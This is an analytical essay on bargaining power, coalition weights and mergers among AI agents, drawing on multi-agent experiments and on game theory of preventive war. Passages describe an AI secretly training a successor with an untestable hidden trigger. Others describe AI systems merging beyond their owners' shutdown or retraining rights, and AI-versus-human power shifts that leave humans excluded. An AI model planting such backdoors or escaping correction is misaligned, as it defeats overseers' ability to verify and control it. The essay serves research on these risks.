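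Smaller models were bad at using the same kind of power. In another part of the study, an agent chose how much to invest and then named its own price to a simple program. Opus 5.5 and Sol made the best possible investment every time. The best available payoff averaged $137,000. GPT-5.6 Luna fell short of it by $88,900 and Claude Haiku 5.5 by $31,800. Most of Luna's shortfall came from offering far more than the program would have accepted. When the prompt explained how the program would react, Luna's shortfall dropped to $37,200 and Haiku's to $5,100.

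Position and skill therefore seem to work together. Agent A might hold a good outside offer for a year without using it, then demand better terms as soon as its owner upgrades the model. An observer would probably attribute the shift in power to the upgrade, even though A had the offer all along. The evidence is indirect, because Shah and colleagues studied open-ended haggling while Yao and colleagues studied short games with exact payoffs. The tasks may explain part of the difference in their results.

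### Votes and the right to propose

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, tested whether voting rules change what a group does. Copies of one model represented three groups and were told to get the best payoff for their own group. One copy chose one plan to put to a vote, and if the plan failed, every group got a fallback payoff.

GPT-4.1 played 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted, each twice under majority rule and twice under unanimity. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 plans passed, and each left one group worse off than the fallback. Only two plans passed under unanimity, and both helped everyone. The groups wanted the same things under both rules, so this is a clear case of position changing a collective choice while goals stay fixed.

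A second experiment used Qwen3-Next-80B and required unanimous agreement. In one game the fallback was worth 41, 42 and 42 points to the three groups. The second group asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The first group controlled the ballot and proposed one worth 77, 33 and 71 instead. The second group vetoed it, and everyone got the fallback.

Of 60 games, 54 ended at the fallback, although each had two plans better for all three groups. No set of positive weights can explain that choice, so these groups had no effective objective of the kind Harsanyi described. The second group could use its veto to block a bad plan but not to put a good one on the ballot. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the number of games ending at the fallback fell to 29.

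Ali counts a plan as harmful if it leaves any group below its fallback, regardless of the weight it gives that group. The vetoed plan was worth 181 points in total and the requested one 169, so a coalition that only added up the points would have chosen the vetoed plan, even though it hurt the second group.

### Numbers

A group's power may also depend on how many members it has. Zhou, Chen and Li (2026), in *Sharing the Road*, had one agent represent all the self-driving cars on a road and another represent all the human drivers. Both agents used Google's Gemma 3 12B. Each agent claimed a share of the road, and they reached a deal if their claims added up to no more than the whole road. Each round of delay cut the value of a deal by 10%. If they hadn't agreed after five rounds, each side got a share in proportion to its number of vehicles.

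Zhou and colleagues ran 1,080 trials and looked most closely at 135 in which both agents had orders to take as much road as possible and had some facts about traffic. Only 43 of these ended in agreement. In those 43, the self-driving cars' share of the road rose consistently with their share of the vehicles (a rank correlation of 0.935), but not in proportion. They got 4.6 percentage points more than a proportional share when they were the minority and 9.1 points less when they were the majority.

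Nash's rule predicts something similar. Suppose A represents 80% of the vehicles and B represents 20%. Their fallback is the proportional split after four rounds of delay. The delay reduces its value to 66%, so it is worth 0.52 to A and 0.13 to B. An immediate deal saves the remaining 0.34. Dividing that equally gives A 70% of the road and B 30%, so A gets only 2.3 times as much road as B despite representing four times as many vehicles.

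The match doesn't prove that the models reasoned this way, since a general preference for even splits would also favour the minority. Deals were rarest when the sides were equal, at one in 15 trials, compared with 42 in 120 when one side was larger. If that holds for other models, coalitions between equal sides might be the hardest to form.

### Whether members keep their positions

Experiments so far have mostly assumed that an agent keeps the goal in its prompt. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which agents seemed to abandon theirs. Eight agents bargained over a shared number for six rounds. Some were told to push it up and the others to push it down, in splits from 1:7 to 7:1. In each round, every agent proposed a new value and scored the others' proposals from 0 to 1. The number then moved by an average of the proposed changes, weighted by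 the scores each proposal had received, so an agent's bargaining weight was its share of its peers' approval.

Han and colleagues counted a violation whenever an agent failed to propose a move in its assigned direction. Violations were most common in the most lopsided groups, where the minority tended to give way. GPT-4.1-mini and an untrained Qwen3-4B committed more violations in later rounds, and for the GPT models the increase was fastest after about the third round. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on examples of agents following their roles, violations stayed low throughout.

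This could mean that group pressure changed what the minority wanted. If so, a coalition's values would move both because the majority has more weight and because the minority is adopting the majority's view.

But an agent with a fixed goal might also give way as a tactic. A proposal that nobody approves of has no effect, so a lone agent may do better by offering a compromise that wins some approval. The agents also got a number after each round showing how far the group had moved towards their proposal, and some may have started trying to raise that number instead of following their orders. We can't tell which explanation is right from the proposals alone. Researchers could test this by taking an agent out of the group after the last round and letting it set the value alone. An agent that still pushed in its assigned direction would have kept its goal.

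The same paper includes a game that shows how behaviour can change without a change in goals. Eight agents each decide whether to collude. Colluders' money grows by 20% if enough agents collude and shrinks by 20% otherwise. Early successes led more agents to collude when two or four colluders were enough, while early failures discouraged them when six or eight were needed. An agent that cared only about money throughout would do the same, because it would have learned what to expect from the others.

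### Five agents on one machine

In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) built a setup very similar to A and B's cluster. Five coding agents had separate programming tasks but could run programs only on one shared machine. Each normally started with 1,000 credits and had 25 minutes for each of up to four tasks. The agents made bids, sent private messages and voted on the order to decide who used the machine next.

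In one test with the model GLM-5.3, one agent started with 500 more credits than the others. It won first place in 45% of rounds when it had over two-thirds of its budget left, 25% when it had between one-third and two-thirds, and 11% when it had less than a third. With five agents, an equal share would be 20%. The agent lost its extra influence as it spent its credits, though the advantage lasted longer with some other models.

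Several recent models also made lasting deals, such as taking turns for the rest of a task. GLM-5.3 agents formed coalitions in 27% of rounds when they could remember earlier rounds, and in none when they couldn't. Some agents kept a deal after it began to work against them, and one explained that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment." This looks like limited commitment, in which old terms outlast the conditions that produced them. But many of these arrangements later broke down, and the agents went back to outbidding each other. Some coalitions also favoured a partner over an outsider with an equally good claim. Smaller and older models rarely did any of this and mostly relied on simple rules, such as letting the shortest job go first.

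The study can't show how the group's objective changed. The rich agent chose when to spend its credits, so its falling win rate reflects its own decisions as well as its loss of power. The agents also had no written value for each minute of machine time, and an agent that got less time may have needed less. In the second task, agents close to their deadlines bid 131 credits on average and the others bid 39. In the third, agents close to their deadlines bid 70 and the others bid 225, apparently because those near their deadlines had learned to tell when a task was hopeless.

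### The missing experiment

No published study seems to hold the agents' goals fixed while shifting power among them over repeated rounds, and then estimate what the group is maximising. A few are similar in one respect. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) puts the same group of agents through a series of negotiations decided by votes, but it studies how trust carries over from one to the next. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) models coalitions as a hedonic game, in which agents care about which group they join but don't bargain over its terms.

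A direct test could use two frozen models as A and B and have them divide a cluster of 100 machines. Each agent's written payoff would be the square root of the number of machines it gets. The curved payoff matters because most of the studies above involve money, points or shares of a fixed total, and in those cases a shift in power can change the split without changing the weights. The agents would remember earlier rounds and wouldn't know which round was the last.

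To check that goals had stayed fixed, the researchers would also ask each agent, alone, to choose between gambles over machines before and after every round. If its goals hadn't changed, its answers should stay the same. An agent could also give strange answers because it plans badly, even with the same goals. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to tell bad planning from changed goals by jointly estimating how an agent values outcomes and how it judges its actions, given what its partner might do next.

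The researchers would then give A a good outside offer in the second round and withdraw it in the third. If the interval rule holds, A should keep some of its extra machines after the withdrawal, whereas it should lose them all if the agents bargain from scratch each round. Repeating the test with the agents' memories wiped between rounds would help show whether A keeps machines by holding B to the old terms, since it can't do that if neither remembers them. The researchers could also run a group whose power never changed, to measure how much the terms vary without a power shift.

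Other versions could replace A with a stronger model or prompt it to be more patient, one change at a time, to compare the effects of skill, instructions and position. The models should also swap roles, so that a model's habit of favouring buyers, for example, isn't mistaken for power.

One split per round wouldn't be enough to find the group's objective, because some pair of weights would fit any split. The agents would have to make several choices in each round, dividing clusters of different sizes and perhaps some storage. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (2025) uses linear programming on data like this to test whether any set of utility functions would make all the group's choices efficient, and if so, reconstructs them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) applies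 the same idea to radars and drones, checking that the agents are coordinating before trying to infer what each one wants.

Checking for efficiency first matters because groups like Ali's, which ended at a fallback that was worse for everyone, have no weights to estimate. If the group passes, estimating its weights is easier than in the studies of radars or married couples, because the researchers wrote the payoffs themselves and don't have to estimate them too. A 60–40 split of the machines would mean a weight of 0.55 for A, and the other choices in that round should give about the same weight. Collective value drift would then be a change in A's weight from one round to the next while the agents' private choices stayed the same.

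Capable models might recognise the game and repeat the textbook answer. Yao and colleagues addressed this by changing the numbers so that a familiar rule, such as investing whenever the option price covers the cost, gave the wrong answer. In the 48 games that tested that rule, every seller followed the new numbers. The same method would work here. For example, A could receive an outside offer that sounds impressive but is worth less than its current share, which should leave the weights unchanged.

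## Fixing the weights by merger or binding institutions

Under full commitment, a coalition's weights stay where its members first set them. Villagers and married couples cannot bind themselves that tightly, but AI agents might be able to, either by merging into a single new agent with the agreed weights built into its goal or by setting up an institution strong enough to hold them to those weights.

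### Who gains from fixed weights

Suppose A and B own 50 machines each and know that one of them will soon own 80 and the other 20, with even odds on which. If each then uses only its own machines, its expected utility is 6.71, the same as it would get from 45 machines for certain. Each would therefore give up as many as 5 machines to fix the split at 50–50 in advance. Agents with linear utility would gain nothing from this insurance, but they would still avoid having to bargain again after every shift in power and spend resources on fallbacks they never use.

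An agent that knows it will rise has less to gain from fixing the weights. Suppose A owns 20 machines this year and will own 80 every year after that, B owns the rest, and both have a discount factor of 0.9. A would do better alone than under a permanent 50–50 split. It would accept a permanent share of at least 72 machines, while B would accept anything above 24. The two can therefore agree on fixed weights, but only if these reflect the power A expects to have, which is much greater than what it has now. B would lend A more than 50 machines this year, and A would give B a few machines every year from then on, although A would do better to stop once it owned its 80 machines.

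### Fighting before the decline

If B can't trust A to keep compensating it, B may act while it is still the stronger of the two. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), showed that this can lead to war between states that understand each other perfectly and whose aims never change. The declining state may fight even if it expects no attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. In a coalition, the declining member fears collective value drift.

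Suppose two members have one unit to divide in each of two periods. Each side loses 0.1 if they fight, and the winner takes everything from then on. The rising member makes the offers. In the second period, the declining member would have a 0.3 probability of winning a fight, so fighting would be worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to it. The rising member will therefore offer it 0.2. In the first period, the rising member can offer at most the whole unit. If the declining member doesn't fight in the first period, it therefore gets at most 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 in total, however strong it is at the start.

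| Declining member's chance of winning now | Value of fighting now | Most it can get by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1 | 1.2 |

A member whose chance will fall from 0.9 to 0.3 fights, and one that starts from 0.6 waits. The switch comes at 0.65.

Both members would do better under a binding agreement than by fighting. If the rising member could bind itself to give the declining member 0.875 in each period, the declining member would get a total of 1.75 instead of 1.7, and the rising member would get 0.25 instead of the 0.1 it can expect from fighting. Without a way to bind itself, the rising member could offer only 0.2 in the second period and the declining member would have to take it, so the promise isn't believable.

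Dai gave another example in 2019. One country has a 0.9 probability of conquering another in a war that would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die instead. But if nobody can enforce the result, the stronger country will invade anyway when it loses the roll, and the weaker country's chance of being conquered rises to 0.99.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Bargaining fails when the amount one side could secure by force rises within a single period by more than a fight would waste, so a slow shift in power is safer than a sudden one of the same size. In the first row of the table, the rising member could secure 0.1 by fighting now and 0.6 by fighting in the next period, a rise of 0.5, while a fight would waste only 0.2.

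It is hard to say how often this happens. Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about 1914, because German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army but also seem to have hoped that Russia would give way over Serbia. The fear probably made them more willing to risk war, but did not cause it by itself. Monteiro and Debs (2018) object in *An Economic Theory of War* that Fearon's and Powell's models imply that rising states will keep the peace while their power grows, yet Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they went to war in the Second World War.

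Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the same theory to AI and expects commitment problems to be especially likely between AI systems and humans, partly because of shifts in power.

According to Fearon, a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength. For this reason, European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. A could likewise sign some of its new machines over to B. A merger goes much further, because neither member keeps any strength of its own.

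### Trade or merge

Two companies that want to cooperate can either trade or merge. If they trade, they have to pay to negotiate and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems but adds agency costs, which arise because managers and staff don't fully share the owners' goals. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, argued that AI systems face the same choice but could merge without the lasting agency costs, because they could build a new AI that has the right goal.

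A and B would first have to agree on weights. These might be 0.58 for A and 0.42 for B, as in the Nash bargain in which A had a fallback worth 16 machines. They would also have to write down the scales of their utilities. Then they would build a successor that maximises the weighted sum, and each would check that it really does. Finally, they would transfer everything they owned to it, including their information. (Dai assumed that the successor would average the founders' beliefs too, although founders who disagree would each expect to do better by betting.)

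After the handover, A has no machines, so it can no longer raise its weight by threatening to take machines elsewhere. Suppose an outside firm offers free use of 64 more machines, for weather models only. Before the merger, A could have used the offer to demand better terms from B. Now the successor accepts it and moves some of the old machines to proteins to maximize the weighted sum. A's project gets 108 machines, and B's gets 56 instead of 34. Both projects benefit, and the weights don't change.

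Dai also considered agents that can't merge but can rewrite themselves. A and B could each adopt the weighted sum as their own goal and keep their own machines. Neither would then want to leave. But they would no longer be fixed-value agents, and each would have to be sure that the other had changed. Dai suggested that a trusted third party could check. This way, a society of AI systems might combine into ever larger blocs but stop at two, since no third party would be left to check the last pair.

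A 2019 post, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, describes a way to cut coordination costs without combining utility functions. Among humans, these costs grow faster than the number of people involved, which limits the size of companies. Copies of a single AI system, all loyal to the same person, could run far larger parts of an economy. The copies would share one goal, so there would be no weights, and on the cluster this arrangement would amount to A buying B out.

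### What could stop a merger

Agreeing on the weights may be the hardest step, because the founders will never bargain over them again. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) lists the contents of a jointly trained successor's model spec, the document describing how it should behave, among the things AI systems might bargain over. In DiGiovanni's model, agents can make binding commitments before the talks begin. If Alice has locked in a demand for 50% and Bob a demand for 70%, the talks fail and each takes its outside option. A merger requires the ability to make binding commitments, but that ability can also prevent a merger. Agents might avoid this by making only partial commitments early on, or by committing to renegotiate if their first demands are incompatible.

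The founders also have to verify the successor. Dai thought it would be much easier to check a new AI during its construction than to prove what code an existing one is running. This is plausible if the goal is a formula in the code, but less so if it is spread through a neural network. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, points out that an AI system could behave badly only on inputs that its testers can't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. A could multiply two huge primes, keep the primes to itself, and secretly train the successor to run nothing but weather models once it sees them. B could test the successor for years without finding the trick. To be safe, B would need to either read the network's goals directly or control every step of the training.

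Even with a sound successor, either founder might back out during the handover. Powell discusses a model of Fearon's in which states bargain over land that makes its owner stronger. The states never fight if each small piece changes the odds of winning only slightly, but they may fight if one piece, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds sharply. When fighting destroys a tenth of everything at stake, a fight is certain only if the odds jump by at least 11 percentage points, even between very patient states. Fearon's example is Finland, which in 1939 refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. One of the main reasons was that the Finns feared he would use the islands to demand more. The refusal led to a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

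A and B could hand over their machines a few at a time, so that no single step changed the balance of power much. The password that controls the whole cluster can't be handed over gradually. If A holds it and gives it up last, B will have transferred its machines while A could still take everything. They might have to split the password into two parts that work only together and release both at the same moment.

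Human owners are a further obstacle to merging. Suppose A's owner has the right to shut A down or retrain it. If that right extends to the successor, A's owner could rewrite the weights after B had handed over its machines, so B would refuse to merge. If it doesn't, A's owner would lose control of everything A had and would probably forbid the merger. Dai raised this in 2019 as a concern about safety research, because if merging is a large advantage, AI systems that humans can correct may lose out to systems that they can't.

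The two owners could agree that any change to the successor needs both their consent. Neither could then raise its own agent's weight alone, but an owner who saw something going wrong couldn't stop it without the other's consent. If either owner could shut the successor down alone, each could bargain by threatening to do so, and the weights could start to shift again.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett thinks that discussions of merging skip a long intermediate stage. AI systems can be better or worse at coordinating, and current ones can't merge. If the ability to coordinate grows gradually, power should concentrate gradually too, and people could see the harm coming and pull back. Barnett expects that if humans hand over control, they will do so when AI systems are only modestly better than humans at coordinating. One reply was that gradual progress doesn't prevent very advanced systems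 from eventually acting as one agent. That is true, but Barnett's argument is mainly about what happens while humans are still in charge.

In Ali's voting games, most groups of agents missed plans that would have helped them all, which supports Barnett's view of the starting point. It is less certain that people would see the change coming, because the owners in Anthropic's market noticed so little.

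### A charter with its own enforcer

Agents that can't merge could still sign contracts. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether self-interested language-model agents will cooperate in a bargaining task. It describes contracts that such agents negotiate and carry out themselves as largely unexplored. In Yao and colleagues' games, the rules of the experiment enforced the binding contracts, but A and B would need another way to enforce theirs.

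Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that parties with different values could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise between them, then give those systems enough power to enforce it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by William MacAskill, describes how a dominant government could use an AGI, a system at least as capable as a person at every task, to enforce a constitution. The government would train the AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It would then put the AGI in charge of the country, or build every police and military AI to obey the constitution. It would store copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident could destroy them all, and periodically reload the original to check that the working versions' goals hadn't changed as they learned. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the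 US Constitution means.

Two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way if each could verify that the other's police and military systems were loyal to the treaty. Both might want this because it would spare them the losses from war and economic conflict.

Under a charter, A and B would each keep their goals and their machines on the cluster, but an enforcer would control the network and stop A if it tried to withdraw its machines. A might keep wanting to leave but be unable to. A merger would leave no separate members with anything to withdraw.

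The enforcer's own goal also has to stay fixed. Storing it is easy with many copies, because the chance that random damage will corrupt most of them falls exponentially as their number grows. Learning is a bigger risk. An enforcer has to keep learning about the world to do its job, and new experience might change its goals if they are mixed up with the rest of its knowledge. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose that in difficult cases the institution should start several fresh copies of the original enforcer, give them the facts and arguments in different orders, and compare their judgments.

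New information should change some of an enforcer's decisions, so the institution also needs a way to tell learning from drift. The essay offers three warning signs:

- The experienced version's wishes plainly contradict the written values.
- A less-informed version hears an accurate summary of those wishes and is confident that they break a rule it never wanted broken.
- The verdict depends on something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the arguments.

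Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution could probably eliminate almost any internal drift it wanted to, though they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They are most confident about a society willing to stop changing altogether.

### The power behind the charter

These methods preserve the meaning of a charter, but the balance of power that makes members obey it can still change. Suppose the enforcer controls 40 machines and A and B control 30 each, so the enforcer can overpower either of them. If A's machines increase by 5% a year and everyone else's by 2%, A will have more machines than the enforcer after about ten years. After about 29 years, A will have more than the enforcer and B combined, so it will be able to leave even if B always sides with the enforcer. This can happen even though the charter's text is the same and every copy of the enforcer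 still wants to apply it. B may then have to offer A better terms, as it would without a charter.

*AGI and Lock-in* avoids this problem in its strongest claims by assuming an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance and acts to keep it. Such an institution might have to prevent anyone else from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival of similar strength, or leaving to settle unclaimed parts of space, but it could otherwise allow people a great deal of freedom. An institution that protects the weights of A and B would also have to control how fast they grow, perhaps by taxing A's new machines heavily enough to stay more powerful than A, so A would be giving up much more than the right to renegotiate.

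MacAskill describes how shares of power might last without an enforcer. If defending a star system is much easier than conquering one, whoever first controls a system may be able to keep it indefinitely. The balance of power would then depend heavily on how people first divided the stars. "Finders keepers" would favour whoever was strongest at the time, and an auction would favour whoever was richest.

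The weights can also be fixed permanently in stages. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their power for 10 years, use that time to secure it for another 20, and then use those years to secure it for another 40. On the cluster, a member that was dominant only briefly might be able to do the same, which would fix the weights on terms the other members had never accepted.

### When the fixed weights are wrong

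Fixed weights protect members against losing bargaining power, but if the founders' utilities are nearly linear, the successor might still drop B's project because A's has become slightly easier. The founders could prevent this by guaranteeing each project at least 20 machines, for example, but the successor would then sometimes have to accept a smaller weighted sum of their utilities.

A charter that fixes shares of the machines, instead of weights, can discourage growth. Suppose A gets 58% of all the machines, whoever pays for them, and its utility is linear. If a new machine costs A as much as it would gain from 0.7 of a machine, buying one is worthwhile for the coalition. But A would get only 0.58 of the new machine, so A wouldn't buy it. A merged successor wouldn't have this problem, because it would count the benefit to both projects.

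When a new member joins, the coalition has to bargain again. The founders can keep the agreed ratio between their own weights, but the coalition's goal will still change by an amount that depends on the newcomer's bargaining power when it joins.

The founders may also learn that their goals were mistaken. A wants weather models because its owner once thought they would be useful. If the owner later finds they are useless, a merged successor will keep running them on 66 machines. MacAskill has a similar worry about moral ideas: if they improve mainly because new generations replace old ones, people who can design their successors to share their views may end moral progress. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that an institution determined to avoid drift could ban philosophical inquiry or even halt technological progress. Values that wouldn't survive careful thought could then last for a very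 long time.

One proposal is to make an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This seems much better than fixing everything, but each approved source gives members something to fight over. If a majority of agents can change the weights, an agent can try to win the vote by copying itself. If changes must be unanimous, a single agent can block a correction that all the others think is necessary.

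The members could instead fix the weights for ten years and then bargain again. That would limit the damage from a mistake, but it would bring back the danger of a fight. A member that expected to be much weaker in ten years would have a reason to attack before the agreement ran out.

### Those outside the founding bargain

Bargaining gives weight to agents that can offer or threaten something. If C has no machines when A and B write their charter, it will probably get no weight. Without a charter, C might acquire machines later and gain some influence through them. An enforcer that fixes the weights and prevents any rival from rising would make C's exclusion permanent. Drift can therefore benefit agents that the founders left out.

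Humans might be among those left out of a merger between AI systems. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people could live comfortably on what they own, like retirees in a foreign country, as long as AI systems kept the peace with humans under the same laws they used among themselves. Dai answered that merged AI systems would not need laws among themselves, so relying on those laws would probably be futile. Barnett is more hopeful, because even very powerful agents usually find that they lose less by working within a legal system than by going to war. A group whose members coordinate unusually well wouldn't necessarily bring that system down.

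Taking part in negotiations may not be enough to protect humans either. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a bargain between humans and AI in which each side is guaranteed only what it would have if the talks failed. For humans, that can be less than they had before AI existed, because an AI that competes with them for land and energy can do them great harm if there is no agreement. They could then accept a peaceful and efficient agreement and still be worse off than if they had never met the AI.

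Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands. In Mohseni's model, humans then need a fifth of all resources to be as well off as they were before. If the AI doesn't care about humans and they can't harm it, both sides can gain from a deal only if the AI would lose more than a fifth of its output without them. If the AI doesn't need humans, both sides can gain only if humans can destroy more than a fifth of what it could produce with all the resources.

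Humans therefore have a reason to fix the weights early, while AI systems still depend on them. But as Mohseni points out, an AI whose power is rising can't credibly promise to keep to today's terms, so humans would need an enforcer that the AI could never overpower. If the enforcer were itself an AI system, humans would have to be sure of its loyalty before making it that strong.
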